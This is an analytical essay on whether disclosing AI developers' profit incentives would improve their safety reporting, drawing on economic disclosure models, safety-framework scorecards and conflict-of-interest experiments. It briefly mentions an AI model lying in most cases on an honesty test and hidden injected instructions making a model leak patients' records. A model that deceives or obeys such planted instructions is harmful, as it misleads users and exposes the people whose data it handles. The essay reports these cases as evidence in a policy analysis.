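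*When Public Signals Backfire* describes an experiment with readers who were not sceptical enough of a sender's silence and who also saw a public signal correlated with the sender's private information. When the signal was more favourable, senders disclosed less and readers judged their silence more generously. Readers could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal. The experiment did not involve motives, but if customers came to treat a developer's high margin as a sign of quality, publishing the margin could affect them in the same way.

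### When disclosure changes the payments

Both models so far treat the adviser's bias as fixed, but in many markets somebody chooses it by deciding what to pay the adviser. *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2010; published in the *American Economic Review* in 2012) models two companies that pay an adviser a commission on each sale. The adviser is separate from both companies, like a consultant who recommends one of two developers' models to the clinic-software firm.

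The consultant privately estimates the probability, q, that developer A's model suits the customer better than developer B's. The consultant also has a stake, w, in making a suitable recommendation, perhaps because of a fine for bad advice. If the developers pay commissions f(A) and f(B), the consultant recommends A whenever

q ≥ 1/2 − [f(A) − f(B)] / 2w

Equal commissions therefore cancel out, and the consultant recommends whichever model is more likely to suit. If A pays more, the consultant also recommends A in some cases where B is the better match. The smaller the consultant's stake, the more a given difference in commissions shifts the advice.

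If commissions are hidden, developer A can pay the consultant more and win more recommendations without lowering its price. If commissions are public, customers notice the increase, realise that the consultant will now recommend A to people it suits less well, and will pay less for A's model. Disclosure therefore makes raising a commission more expensive for the developer, and Inderst and Ottaviani find that it reduces both companies' commissions.

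If the two companies have equal costs, lower commissions make no difference to the advice. If one has lower costs, it earns more on each sale and pays the higher commission. The higher commission can be useful because, when the two models are about equally suitable, it's efficient to recommend the one that is cheaper to supply. Disclosure reduces this company's commission by more than its rival's, so the consultant recommends its model less often.

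In the following example, a suitable model is worth 150 to the customer and an unsuitable one is worth 50. A's model costs 40 to supply and B's costs 60. All values of q are equally likely, and customers can buy only what the consultant recommends. It is efficient for the consultant to recommend A 60% of the time. The other figures are new calculations from the paper's equations.

| Consultant's stake | Commissions from A and B, hidden | Commissions from A and B, disclosed | A recommended, hidden | A recommended, disclosed |
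|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 70.8 and 69.2 | 45.4 and 44.6 | 65% | 59% |
| 20 | 56.8 and 53.2 | 31.3 and 28.8 | 59% | 56% |

When commissions are hidden, a consultant with little at stake recommends A too often, and disclosure brings the advice closer to the efficient rate. But if the consultant has more at stake, the advice is already almost at that rate, and disclosure moves it further away. In an interview for Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, Ottaviani accordingly described disclosure as good policy where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter, and defended competition through commissions as a source of efficiency.

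Efficiency here means the total gain to everyone, including what the developers save on costs. Customers in this model gain nothing on average under either regime, because companies charge the full amount that customers expect the recommended product to be worth. If suitability is all that matters, disclosure improves the advice in both rows of the table, because the best match comes from recommending A exactly half the time and disclosure moves the consultant closer to that. A health-data regulator who cares about leaked records and not about developers' costs would therefore have little reason, based on this model, to object to disclosure.

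In the model, rules can also interfere with each other. Inderst and Ottaviani find that under full disclosure, fining the consultant for unsuitable advice makes the outcome less efficient. They add that this result holds only if disclosure covers every incentive, which is hard when companies can pay for research, travel or training instead of commissions. It also requires customers to work out correctly how a difference in commissions affects the advice.

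### How rules about motives affect testing

Onuchic's published model takes the adviser's evidence as given. The 2022 version adds an earlier stage in which the seller chooses how precise a test to buy. Buyers can see which test the seller bought, even if the seller later withholds the result. Onuchic proves that, when demand is linear, the seller buys a less precise test the more likely buyers are to learn the seller's motives. If buyers are certain to learn those motives, the seller buys no information.

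When demand is linear, good results raise sales by exactly as much as bad results lower them. A test is therefore worth paying for only if steering is possible, and transparency prevents steering.

One of Onuchic's examples makes it possible to measure the effect. Value and profitability are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. A test of precision θ reports the true value with probability θ and a meaningless random number otherwise. If the probability of a sale equals the buyer's estimate, the seller earns an average of 1/4 without evidence. If buyers learn the seller's motives with probability τ, a test adds

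(1 − τ) · θ / 32

to that payoff. Now suppose, purely for illustration, that a test of precision θ costs θ²/64. The seller does best by choosing θ = 1 − τ. It buys a perfect test if its motives are sure to stay hidden, one that works half the time if buyers have an even chance of learning them, and none if they always learn them.

The effect is weaker with curved demand but doesn't necessarily disappear. In the earlier worked example with convex demand, the developer earns 0.125 per product without evidence, about 0.182 with evidence and hidden motives, and 0.167 with evidence and transparency. Evidence is therefore worth about 0.057 to the developer if its motives are hidden and 0.042 if they aren't. The developer would run a test costing 0.05 per product only if its motives were hidden. At that cost, transparency would reduce the customer's share of the gain from full evidence from 72%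 to zero, instead of raising it to 100%.

Onuchic notes that transparency may also reduce testing when the seller can't commit to a disclosure rule. So the earlier conclusion, that transparency never hurts the customer in that version of the model, holds only for evidence that already exists.

Inderst and Ottaviani reach a similar result through a different mechanism. In their model, the adviser can invest in training before the companies set their commissions, and the companies have equal costs. Better-informed advice makes customers willing to pay more. When commissions are hidden, competition leads the companies to pay this extra money to the adviser, who therefore profits from the training. When commissions are disclosed, the companies keep the money, so the adviser invests less.

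Even with hidden commissions, the adviser tends to invest too little in learning which product is better. Companies compete hardest for recommendations when the adviser is unsure, so a well-informed adviser gives them fewer close cases to compete over. A large enough penalty for unsuitable advice can offset this, but a very large one leads the adviser to invest too much.

In both models, the motive rule discourages testing because it removes the adviser's profit from the evidence. The rule does not discourage an adviser that would test anyway, for example to get results it needs to fix its own product. Neither model includes that use of a test.

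### How rules about results affect testing

A rule that compels a developer to publish its test results prevents the developer from running a test and keeping quiet about a bad outcome. Unlike disclosure of commercial incentives, it reveals nothing about the developer's margins.

Matthews and Postlewaite showed in 1985 that such a rule can stop sellers from testing even when tests are free. On the concave demand curve from the earlier table, a developer sells 36% of the time with a published score of 20, 96% with an 80, and 75% if customers know only that the two scores are equally likely. Without a disclosure rule, a developer can't convince customers that it hasn't tested. If they believed it, the developer could test in secret, publish an 80 and keep quiet about a 20. Customers therefore treat silence as a 20, and the developer tests and publishes, selling 66% of the time on average.

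If a well-enforced law requires developers to publish their test results, a developer that publishes nothing must not have tested. Customers then estimate its score at 50, and it sells 75% of the time. The developer is better off not knowing its score, so it turns down the free test, and customers see no results even though the law was meant to reveal them all.

The last section's figure of 100% for the customer's gain under compulsory publication therefore holds only if the developer already has the evidence.

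Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, consider product tests that cost some companies more than others. As in Dye's model, companies with bad results can withhold them and look like companies that haven't tested.

Suppose, for example, that customers value a harmless model at anything between 0 and 100, with all values equally common. The model's expected harm to a customer is either 0 or 40, with equal probability. Supplying the model costs nothing, half of all developers can test for harm, and each developer charges the price that earns it the most. A developer's profit per potential customer is then 25 if customers expect no harm, 16 if they expect 20, and 9 if they expect 40.

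Under a compulsory rule, a developer that tests earns 25 if it finds no harm and 9 if it finds harm, which averages 17. One that doesn't test earns 16, so a test is worth 1. Under a voluntary rule, a developer that finds no harm publishes and earns 25. One that finds harm stays silent, as do developers that haven't tested. Customers expect harm of 26.7 from any silent developer, so it earns 13.4 whether or not it has tested. A test is worth 5.8 under this rule, because it gives the developer an even chance of earning 25 instead of 13.4 and can't leave it worse off.

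| Cost of a test | Rule | Developers that test | Average gain to customers | Total gain, after testing costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Compulsory | Half | 8.25 | 24.5 |
| 0.5 | Voluntary | Half | 8.17 | 24.25 |
| 2 | Compulsory | None | 8.00 | 24 |
| 2 | Voluntary | Half | 8.17 | 23.5 |

Customers prefer the compulsory rule when the test is cheap and the voluntary rule when it is expensive. In the second case, however, the extra testing costs developers more than it is worth to them and their customers combined. The total gain can also be higher under the voluntary rule: if nine in ten developers could test at a cost of 1.2, it would be 24.15, compared with 24 under the compulsory rule.

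Polinsky and Shavell likewise prove that either rule can produce the better total outcome, and say they found no simple way to describe when each does. They explain that voluntary disclosure can do better because companies test too little under the compulsory rule. A company pays for the test but collects only part of the benefit. If demand is linear, the test is worth half as much to the company as to society. Being free to conceal bad news makes the test worth more to the company, which can make up for some of this shortfall.

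Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, finds that voluntary disclosure gives people too strong an incentive to acquire information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Some tests only help one seller take sales from another, as when a developer pays to prove that its model is slightly above average. Nothing is lost if developers run fewer of these tests. But a test showing that the clinic-software firm should not connect an assistant to patients' records is valuable, because the firm can act on the result.

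Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules have the same effect if a company has to compensate customers for all the harm its product causes, because customers then no longer care how risky the product is. The company still has a reason to test, because it needs to know how much compensation to build into its price. If it is liable only for negligence, it takes enough care to avoid liability and customers bear the remaining harm, so the choice of disclosure rule matters again.

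Customers can sometimes reduce the harm themselves, as the clinic-software firm could by having staff check more replies. If the company is liable for harm unless customers fail to take reasonable care, it has a reason to publish even bad results, because customers will then take the right precautions and the company will pay less compensation.

The compulsory rule also depends on enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell assume that a government can find out whether a company holds test results, since it can demand documents and take testimony under oath, while a private auditor can't certify that a company knows nothing. If the government couldn't find out either, a company could test and conceal the result as before. Compulsory publication would no longer discourage testing if the government could dictate exactly which tests companies run.

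### Testing to win an argument

A developer may also test because it thinks customers are wrong about its product. In a 2009 model by Che and Kartik, which Onuchic summarises, the adviser and the person advised want the same thing but start with different beliefs. The adviser may invest more in evidence when the two disagree more.

Suppose the clinic-software firm expects a model to score 40 and the developer expects 60. The developer then expects a perfect test to raise the firm's estimate by 20 points on average. If both expected 50, the developer would expect no change on average. Disagreement thus gives the developer a reason to pay for evidence.

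This could be a reason to consult an adviser with different views, but it isn't a reason to hide motives. The developer in this example has an incentive to test because it knows the firm disagrees with it, and requiring the developer to publish its margins would not remove that disagreement.

Adding more advisers may not produce more evidence either. According to Onuchic again, Kartik, Lee and Suen found in 2017 that a person may prefer to consult one biased expert even when others are available, because when several are consulted, each relies on the others to gather information and so gathers less. If the clinic-software firm asked the developer and two outside evaluators to test the same model, each might put in less effort than it would alone.

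## Whether an AI developer matches the models

The strongest theoretical case against incentive disclosure is Onuchic's result that a developer may respond to it by publishing nothing. This result requires that customers don't already know the developer's motives, that the developer can commit to a disclosure rule, and that demand is concave. The models of cheap talk and honest silence require neither commitment nor concave demand, but they do require customers to be unsure which way the developer is biased. All of these models also assume that the reader is a customer. Some of these conditions fit AI developers much better than others do.

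### What customers know about the developer's profits

Stating in a system card that the developer wants to make a sale would change nothing, because the clinic-software firm already knows it. But the firm can't see how much the developer earns on each product.

Published prices don't show which model earns a developer more. Developers usually bill by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. Suppose a million tokens cost $10 on the large model and $1 on the small one. If running the models costs the developer $9.50 and $0.20, it earns more per token on the small model, although customers would probably guess the opposite.

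Whether a provider profits from extra messages also depends on its contract. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI provider that sells to competing firms, such as travel agencies that use chatbots. If the provider charges by the token, it can earn a margin on every extra message. If it charges a subscription, each firm covers the running costs and pays a fixed sum on top, so extra messages add nothing to the provider's profit. The clinic-software firm knows its own contract but not the developer's running costs or the terms other customers get. The developer may also earn less on the same model when it sells through a cloud company that keeps a share of the revenue.

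Some customers might learn part of this from leaks or analysts' estimates. Onuchic shows that, with linear demand, the seller chooses which evidence to publish as if nobody could see its motives, unless buyers are certain to see them. A small leak would therefore not have the effects of a transparency rule.

The best reply is that hidden margins matter only if they influence what the developer publishes, and its safety staff may never look at them. Onuchic describes brokerages in which internal barriers protect research from commercial pressure, but the sales team still decides which research to show clients. Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI developers separate research from sales. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, seven of twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also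 zero. These scores cover only what companies have written down, so they are not evidence that sales staff shape safety reports.

### Which way the developer leans

A developer usually gains when customers think its model is safer than it is. But in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI warned that the most advanced models, including their own, were dangerous, and critics replied that both companies stood to profit from saying so. If the critics are right, readers can't assume a developer will always play down its models' risks.

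Some critics say that AI companies' warnings about their technology also advertise it. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026), Serazio, a professor of communication, argues that describing AI as powerful enough to end civilisation makes it sound easily capable of office tasks such as email. Serazio accepts that the risks can be real but says the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to. Experts and former government evaluators interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought the companies, which hoped to sell shares soon, were also seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, added that talk of extinction distracts from present harms such as the military use of AI.

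The other charge is that warnings lead to rules that burden rivals. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026) argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing proposed by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It predicts that restrictions on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would push their users towards companies like Anthropic. *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, likewise attributes the warnings to a wish to preserve market dominance.

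The critics have interests of their own. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models. Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers of every kind, and Meta, which has released open-weight models, were among the companies that signed a July letter against premature restrictions on these models, according to *Nvidia and 20-plus companies warn against ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Su, 2026).

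*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the fullest reply. It cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Several prominent researchers gave the same warnings after leaving AI companies, some at great financial cost. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before he worked in the technology industry.

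This is good evidence that the companies didn't invent the danger to sell their products. But it doesn't rebut Serazio's argument, because a sincere warning can still bring in customers.

Amodei replied on X to the concern about the burden on rivals, saying that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the leading companies and spare smaller ones. California's SB 53, for example, exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue. This is a fair answer for start-ups but a weaker one for the open-weight models that compete most closely with Anthropic's, since Amodei also supports testing those models as they approach the frontier.

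Anthropic has since gone beyond issuing warnings and delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, according to a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Amodei calls this a substantial delay in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is hard to explain as advertising, although a company courting investors may also benefit from looking careful. Some critics with no model to sell wanted much more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible.

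How well the economic models fit an AI developer depends on how it gains when a reader believes a particular finding. A report that an AI model can break into well-defended networks might impress some customers but alarm a regulator. A report that hidden instructions can make the model release patients' records would not impress anyone. The direction of the developer's bias is therefore fairly clear on the clinic-software firm's main question, and the economic models in which opposite biases cancel out don't fit. Those models fit better when the firm reads about dangerous capabilities.

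A developer may still want to discourage sales of a product that loses money, such as a very heavily used flat-rate subscription. Onuchic shows that in that case, if the developer can commit and demand is concave, transparency leads it to publish everything about the products that lose money and nothing about those that make money.

### Safety frameworks as commitments

Safety frameworks are the closest thing AI developers have to a binding disclosure rule. Twelve companies published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where major developers promised to maintain and follow such policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored these frameworks against risk-management practice in other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured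 their risk relative to competitors', which could let standards slip across the industry.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether developers keep their promises. The table draws on cases described in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* and on the training delay that Amodei announced in November.

| Developer | Promise | What it did |
|---|---|---|
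| xAI | Not to deploy a model that lies more than half the time on a test called MASK | Released a coding model with a score of 71.9% a week later, and said the rule didn't apply to it. A later model scored 49% |
| OpenAI | To add safeguards against misaligned behaviour when a model reached "High" capability in cybersecurity | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with measures that, it acknowledged, might not appear to meet the standard. It called the wording of its framework ambiguous |
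| Google | To evaluate a model again after a material increase in performance | Relied on an older model's evaluations when an updated "Deep Think" mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, against 31.1% for the older model. It said further safety checks had been satisfactory |
| Anthropic | To pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds | Dropped the promise in February 2026, then chose to delay a training run in November |

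These cases include different kinds of failure. OpenAI and xAI disputed what their rules covered, while Anthropic openly changed its rule. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said the company couldn't bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". The delay in November shows that a developer may voluntarily do what it no longer promises to do, but customers can't rely on that.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found the same trend more widely, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all having weakened or dropped promises to pause near dangerous thresholds. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI risk, and its reviewers share many of its concerns, but readers can check the main evidence by comparing successive versions of the published policies.

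Most of these promises concern when to test a model or hold it back. Onuchic's harmful case requires a developer to keep quiet about excellent results even when publishing them would win sales, which is a stranger commitment. A company that drops promises once they become expensive seems unlikely to keep it.

Customers would also struggle to enforce it. The clinic-software firm won't find out that its model was unsafe unless an attack succeeds and somebody notices.

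Laws are making frameworks more binding. California and New York require large developers to publish a framework and follow it, and in California a violation can cost up to $1 million. But according to Gallagher, Anthropic wrote a separate, less detailed document to comply with the Californian law, so its most detailed promises remained voluntary. Even a law that makes developers keep promises to test and report does not help them hide good news.

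A developer could also commit to silence less formally, by reporting the same list of tests for every model, so that customers read nothing into the absence of any other result. If it then published an extra test with a very good score, customers would ask about that test the next time. This might sustain some silence about good results, but only while the developer cares more about avoiding those questions than about the sales it loses by staying silent.

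The version of Onuchic's model without commitment is therefore the better guide for most developers. In that version, transparency can do harm only by discouraging tests.

### How good the customer's alternatives are

If a developer could commit, the effect of transparency would depend on the shape of demand. Let F(x) be the chance that one rival's model is worth less than x to the customer. If the rivals' values are independent and all models cost the same, the chance that the developer beats every one of n rivals is

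p(x) = F(x)ⁿ

In *Competitive Advertising and Pricing*, Boleslavsky, Hwang and Kim (2018) use the power n − 1 because they count all n firms in the market, including the seller. As before, more rivals make the curve more convex, but the rivals' quality matters too.

The table compares an average rival, whose value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, with a weak rival, whose value is usually low and averages 33. The weak rival corresponds to the concave curve F(x) = 2x − x² from the earlier examples. The developer's own score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, its motives are public, and it commits to the rule for publishing scores that makes a sale most likely. The figures are new calculations from Onuchic's condition for publishing a score.

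| Number of rivals | Published scores if rivals are average | Published scores if rivals are weak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indifferent | None |
| 2 | All | Only those below 15 |
| 3 | All | Only those below 33 |
| 5 | All | Only those below 49 |
| 10 | All | Only those below 65 |

When rivals are weak, competition leads the developer to publish more results, but only its worst ones. Customers with several options rarely buy a model they know is poor, so the developer loses few sales by publishing a low score, and doing so makes customers think better of the models whose scores it withholds. It has no such reason to publish high scores, because customers already buy most of the time when it publishes nothing, and revealing its best models would make the remaining ones harder to sell. The clinic-software firm would learn which models to avoid but not which is best.

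Companies can also respond to competition by changing prices, which this calculation leaves out. In a later draft, Hwang, Kim and Boleslavsky (2022) let companies choose both their prices and the information they provide. Intense competition still leads companies to give precise information, but its effect on prices and customers' overall gains is ambiguous. In some other models, two competing sellers withhold information about quality because publishing it would set off a price war.

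The AI market has several strong competitors. Amodei estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) describes Chinese laboratories as the global default for models that users can download and modify. Any company with suitable computers can run such a model, so its original developer can't keep the price far above running costs. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that these cheaper models are eroding the commercial advantage of the big American laboratories.

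This suggests convex demand for routine work that many models do well, but it shows only that customers have alternatives, not how often they use them. A company that already uses several models, choosing the best one for each task, can switch with almost no effort. The clinic-software firm can't switch as easily. Tsoy assumes that firms can make a provider's model safer for their own uses by training it further on their private data. A firm that has done this would have to repeat at least the training and its own safety checks on a new model.

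A rival's model is also a good alternative only if the customer has reason to trust it, and few of the Chinese models that SemiAnalysis examined had published safety results. A firm worried about leaked records may therefore see only a handful of weak options in a crowded market. Its demand could then be concave over much of the range, even though a firm that wants cheap translations would find the same market very competitive.

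### When the reader is a regulator

The health-data regulator doesn't buy anything. If it acts against a model only when it estimates the safety score to be below some threshold, a score just above the threshold protects the developer as well as a perfect score does. The result then depends on how the threshold compares with the regulator's initial estimate.

The four equally likely scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 average 50, so if the threshold is 45, the regulator doesn't act when it hears nothing. No developer gains by publishing, so all can stay silent without any commitment, and models with scores of 20 and 40 escape action. Publishing the developers' margins would make no difference as long as the regulator's estimate stayed above 45.

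If the threshold is 55, the regulator acts whenever a developer says nothing. Developers with scores of 60 or 80 therefore publish, and the regulator acts against exactly those models that score below 55. A developer could do better only if it could commit in advance to a disclosure rule. It would publish four in seven of its scores of 20 and stay silent about everything else. The regulator's estimate after silence would then be exactly 55, and it would act 14% of the time instead of 50%.

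If the developer could commit in advance to a rule for what it discloses, making its margins public would change which models avoid regulatory action. In the four-case example, each sale earns 10 or 1 and each score is 80 or 20. If the regulator's threshold is 60, the developer can stay silent about every model that scores 80 and half of those that score 20 without triggering action.

| Model | Regulator acts if margins are hidden | Regulator acts if margins are public |
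|---|---|---|
| Score of 80, either margin | Never | Never |
| Score of 20, earns 10 | Never | Half the time |
| Score of 20, earns 1 | Always | Half the time |

The developer hides the same number of bad scores whether or not its profit margins are public. It protects all its most profitable models when margins are hidden, but when they are public, it can no longer use good scores on low-margin models to protect high-margin models with bad scores.

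This strategy requires the developer to publish some results that it knows will lead to action against it, and there is evidence that this is hard. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, said its thresholds created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities. Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. But if a developer can adjust its judgement of what a test shows, its report becomes closer to cheap talk than to verifiable evidence, and the regulator can't simply trust even a published pass.

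Incentive disclosure can help a regulator by lowering its initial estimate. In the earlier example where nine in ten high-margin models scored 20, learning that a model had a high margin reduced the estimate from 50 to 26. A regulator with a threshold of 45 would then stop accepting silence, and a developer with a good result would have to publish it.

Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that US Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal agency, already evaluates some developers' models, according to ABC News. A regulator that can run its own tests depends much less on what developers choose to publish, so it has less need to know their motives.

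### Which model fits which developer

The table gives the closest model for each situation and its prediction if the developer's incentives become public.

| Developer and market | Closest model | Predicted effect of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone already knows how much the developer gains from each sale | Grossman's and Milgrom's unravelling | None |
| Margins vary but every sale is profitable, and the developer can't commit | Onuchic, without commitment | None on sharing existing findings, but possibly fewer tests |
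| Some sales lose money, and the developer can't commit | Onuchic, without commitment | Customers see more of the existing findings, but the developer may run fewer tests |
| The developer can commit, every sale is profitable and customers have one weak alternative | Onuchic, concave demand | It publishes nothing |
| The developer can commit, every sale is profitable and customers have two or more average alternatives | Onuchic, convex demand | It publishes everything |
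| Nobody can check the developer's claims, and it may lean either way | Li and Madarász's cheap talk | Its advice becomes vaguer or useless |
| The developer may have no evidence and may lean either way | Li and Liu's honest silence | Slight harm if the lean is small, benefit if it is large |
| A consultant recommends models in return for commissions | Inderst and Ottaviani's commissions | Lower commissions and more suitable recommendations |
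| The reader is a regulator that expects most models to pass | Threshold example, estimate above the threshold | None, unless the incentives make the regulator more suspicious |
| The reader is a regulator that expects most models to fail, and the developer can't commit | Threshold example, estimate below the threshold | None, because developers with passing results already publish them |

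## Laboratory experiments on disclosed conflicts of interest

Experiments show how people actually behave, whereas the economic models assume that advisers and customers work out each other's best responses. In most of the experiments, one participant advises another who knows less, and the researchers vary whether the person being advised learns how the adviser earns money.

Participants who received no disclosure usually had little reason to suspect a conflict of interest. The clinic-software firm already knows that the developer wants a sale, so under a disclosure rule it would learn only how much the developer gains. Most of the experiments therefore test a larger change in what people know than a disclosure rule would produce.

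### Jars of coins and houses

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) reports the best-known experiment, in which 147 paid students valued jars of coins, acting as either advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators read an adviser's suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and wrote down their own estimate. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full results.

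Estimators in all three groups earned more for accurately estimating the money in the jars, which averaged $18.16. In one group, advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the estimate rose above the true value, up to a limit. In only one of these two groups, a note in large bold type under the adviser's suggestion disclosed this incentive.

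| Average | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high estimates, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high estimates, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus the adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
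| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Disclosure more than doubled the amount by which advisers exaggerated. Estimators who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice rose by $4. They earned about a fifth less than estimators who did not know about the conflict.

The evidence that disclosure made advice worse is stronger than the evidence that it made estimators earn less. If disclosure had no effect, a gap in earnings this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. People also tend to undervalue jars of coins, so some of the exaggeration pushed estimates towards the truth. With disclosure, the average estimate was almost exactly right, although individual estimates were further out. Cain also recalculated earnings, treating the private estimates of advisers without a conflict as the true values. On this measure, estimators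 earned $1.89 without disclosure and $1.42 with it, a clearer difference.

A second experiment, with 261 people, avoided this problem by using houses, which participants could value fairly well. Each estimator kept the same adviser for four rounds. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $204,000. Those paid for high estimates suggested about $236,000 if their conflict stayed hidden and $255,000 if they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. This time disclosure made estimators discount the advice significantly more, which tended to improve their estimates. But the advisers' extra exaggeration outweighed this improvement, and *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) reports that estimators again earned less with disclosure.

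Advisers in both experiments could write down any number they liked. An AI developer has similar freedom when it judges whether a risk is "low", but not when it reports a score on a public test that customers can rerun.

### Why advisers exaggerated more

Cain proposes two causes for advisers giving more biased advice after disclosure. One is strategic exaggeration: advisers expect a warned listener to discount their advice, so they inflate it to compensate. The other is moral licensing: advisers feel freer to give biased advice because the listener has been warned. Learning that listeners barely discount their advice should stop advisers who exaggerate strategically, but it would not restrain those who feel licensed.

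Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) tested the two causes separately in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. According to Loewenstein and colleagues' summary, many of the advisers who changed their advice after disclosure exaggerated more. A smaller group toned their advice down because they thought a warned listener would dismiss obvious exaggeration. In the test of moral licensing, participants judged deliberately misleading someone to be less unethical if the conflict had been disclosed. Loewenstein and colleagues call this strong evidence of licensing, but the test measured how people judge biased advice, not whether they give it.

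In *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013), advisers could win a prize only by persuading someone to enter the worse of two lotteries. Those who succeeded then chose a lottery for themselves in private. The better one was chosen by 33% of those whose conflict had stayed hidden, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed it. Sah and colleagues suggest that advisers with hidden conflicts chose the worse lottery to convince themselves that they hadn't misled anyone, and that disclosure removed the guilt. When they repeated the experiment with larger prizes, the figures were 44% and 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance among 32 advisers.

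*Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (Ismayilov and Potters, 2013) reports that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. To tell strategic responses from moral ones, Ismayilov and Potters also measured how advisers expected listeners to react. Advisers didn't expect a drastic reaction, and they found deception no more acceptable with disclosure than without it.

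A disclosure rule may also cause little additional moral licensing in the AI market. Customers have always known that developers profit from sales, so if warning customers is enough to ease a developer's conscience, the developer already has that excuse. A new rule seems more likely to increase strategic exaggeration, since a developer that publishes a very high margin could expect more scepticism from customers and exaggerate its claims to compensate.

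### What people do with a warning

To discount advice correctly, a listener has to know how far the adviser's interests have distorted it, and disclosure doesn't provide that. People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it, a tendency called anchoring. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone who wanted an artificially high or low answer. The figures strongly influenced the students' estimates, and the warnings made no significant difference.

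Robertson (2010), in *Biased Advice*, repeated the estimators' half of the coin-jar experiment online, using the original advisers' average advice. Participants' average error, measured against the private estimates of advisers without a conflict, was $3.56 with unbiased advice, $4.85 with biased advice and no disclosure, and $6.49 with biased advice and disclosure.

Robertson gave the last group the more exaggerated advice that the original advisers had offered after disclosure, so the experiment confirms that people can't correct for advice that has become worse. It doesn't show that disclosure does harm when the advice stays the same. Robertson does find that disclosure may hurt people when an adviser has a conflict but gives sound advice anyway, which would matter to a customer reading an honest developer's system card. Participants with no adviser missed the true value by $11.65 on average,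 so ignoring an interested party's advice can also lead to errors.

Most participants in these experiments were students or members of the public, whereas many AI customers are companies with engineers and lawyers. Specialists don't necessarily use disclosures better. Robertson describes a trial in which Silverman and colleagues gave physicians summaries of research on a new drug, with and without disclosed conflicts of interest. The disclosures had no significant effect on how likely the physicians were to prescribe the drug. The clinic-software firm's position is closer to this trial than to the coin-valuing experiments, because the physicians were trained readers judging evidence from an interested source. But they may have assumed a conflict even when the summary didn't mention one, in which case they learned nothing new from the disclosure.

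The kind of interest can matter as well. In another experiment that Robertson describes, Weinfurt and colleagues asked people whether they would join a hypothetical medical trial. People were less willing if the researchers disclosed owning part of a company with an interest in the result than if they disclosed a payment for each patient or disclosed nothing. An AI developer's fee for each message is more like the payment for each patient, so disclosing it might not put customers off. There was no objectively right answer about joining the trial, so the experiment can't show whether disclosure improved people's decisions.

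Disclosing a conflict of interest can make an adviser seem more honest. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when the adviser also told them that the law required the disclosure. A rule for AI developers could require them to say the same, so that customers don't take a mandatory disclosure as a sign of honesty.

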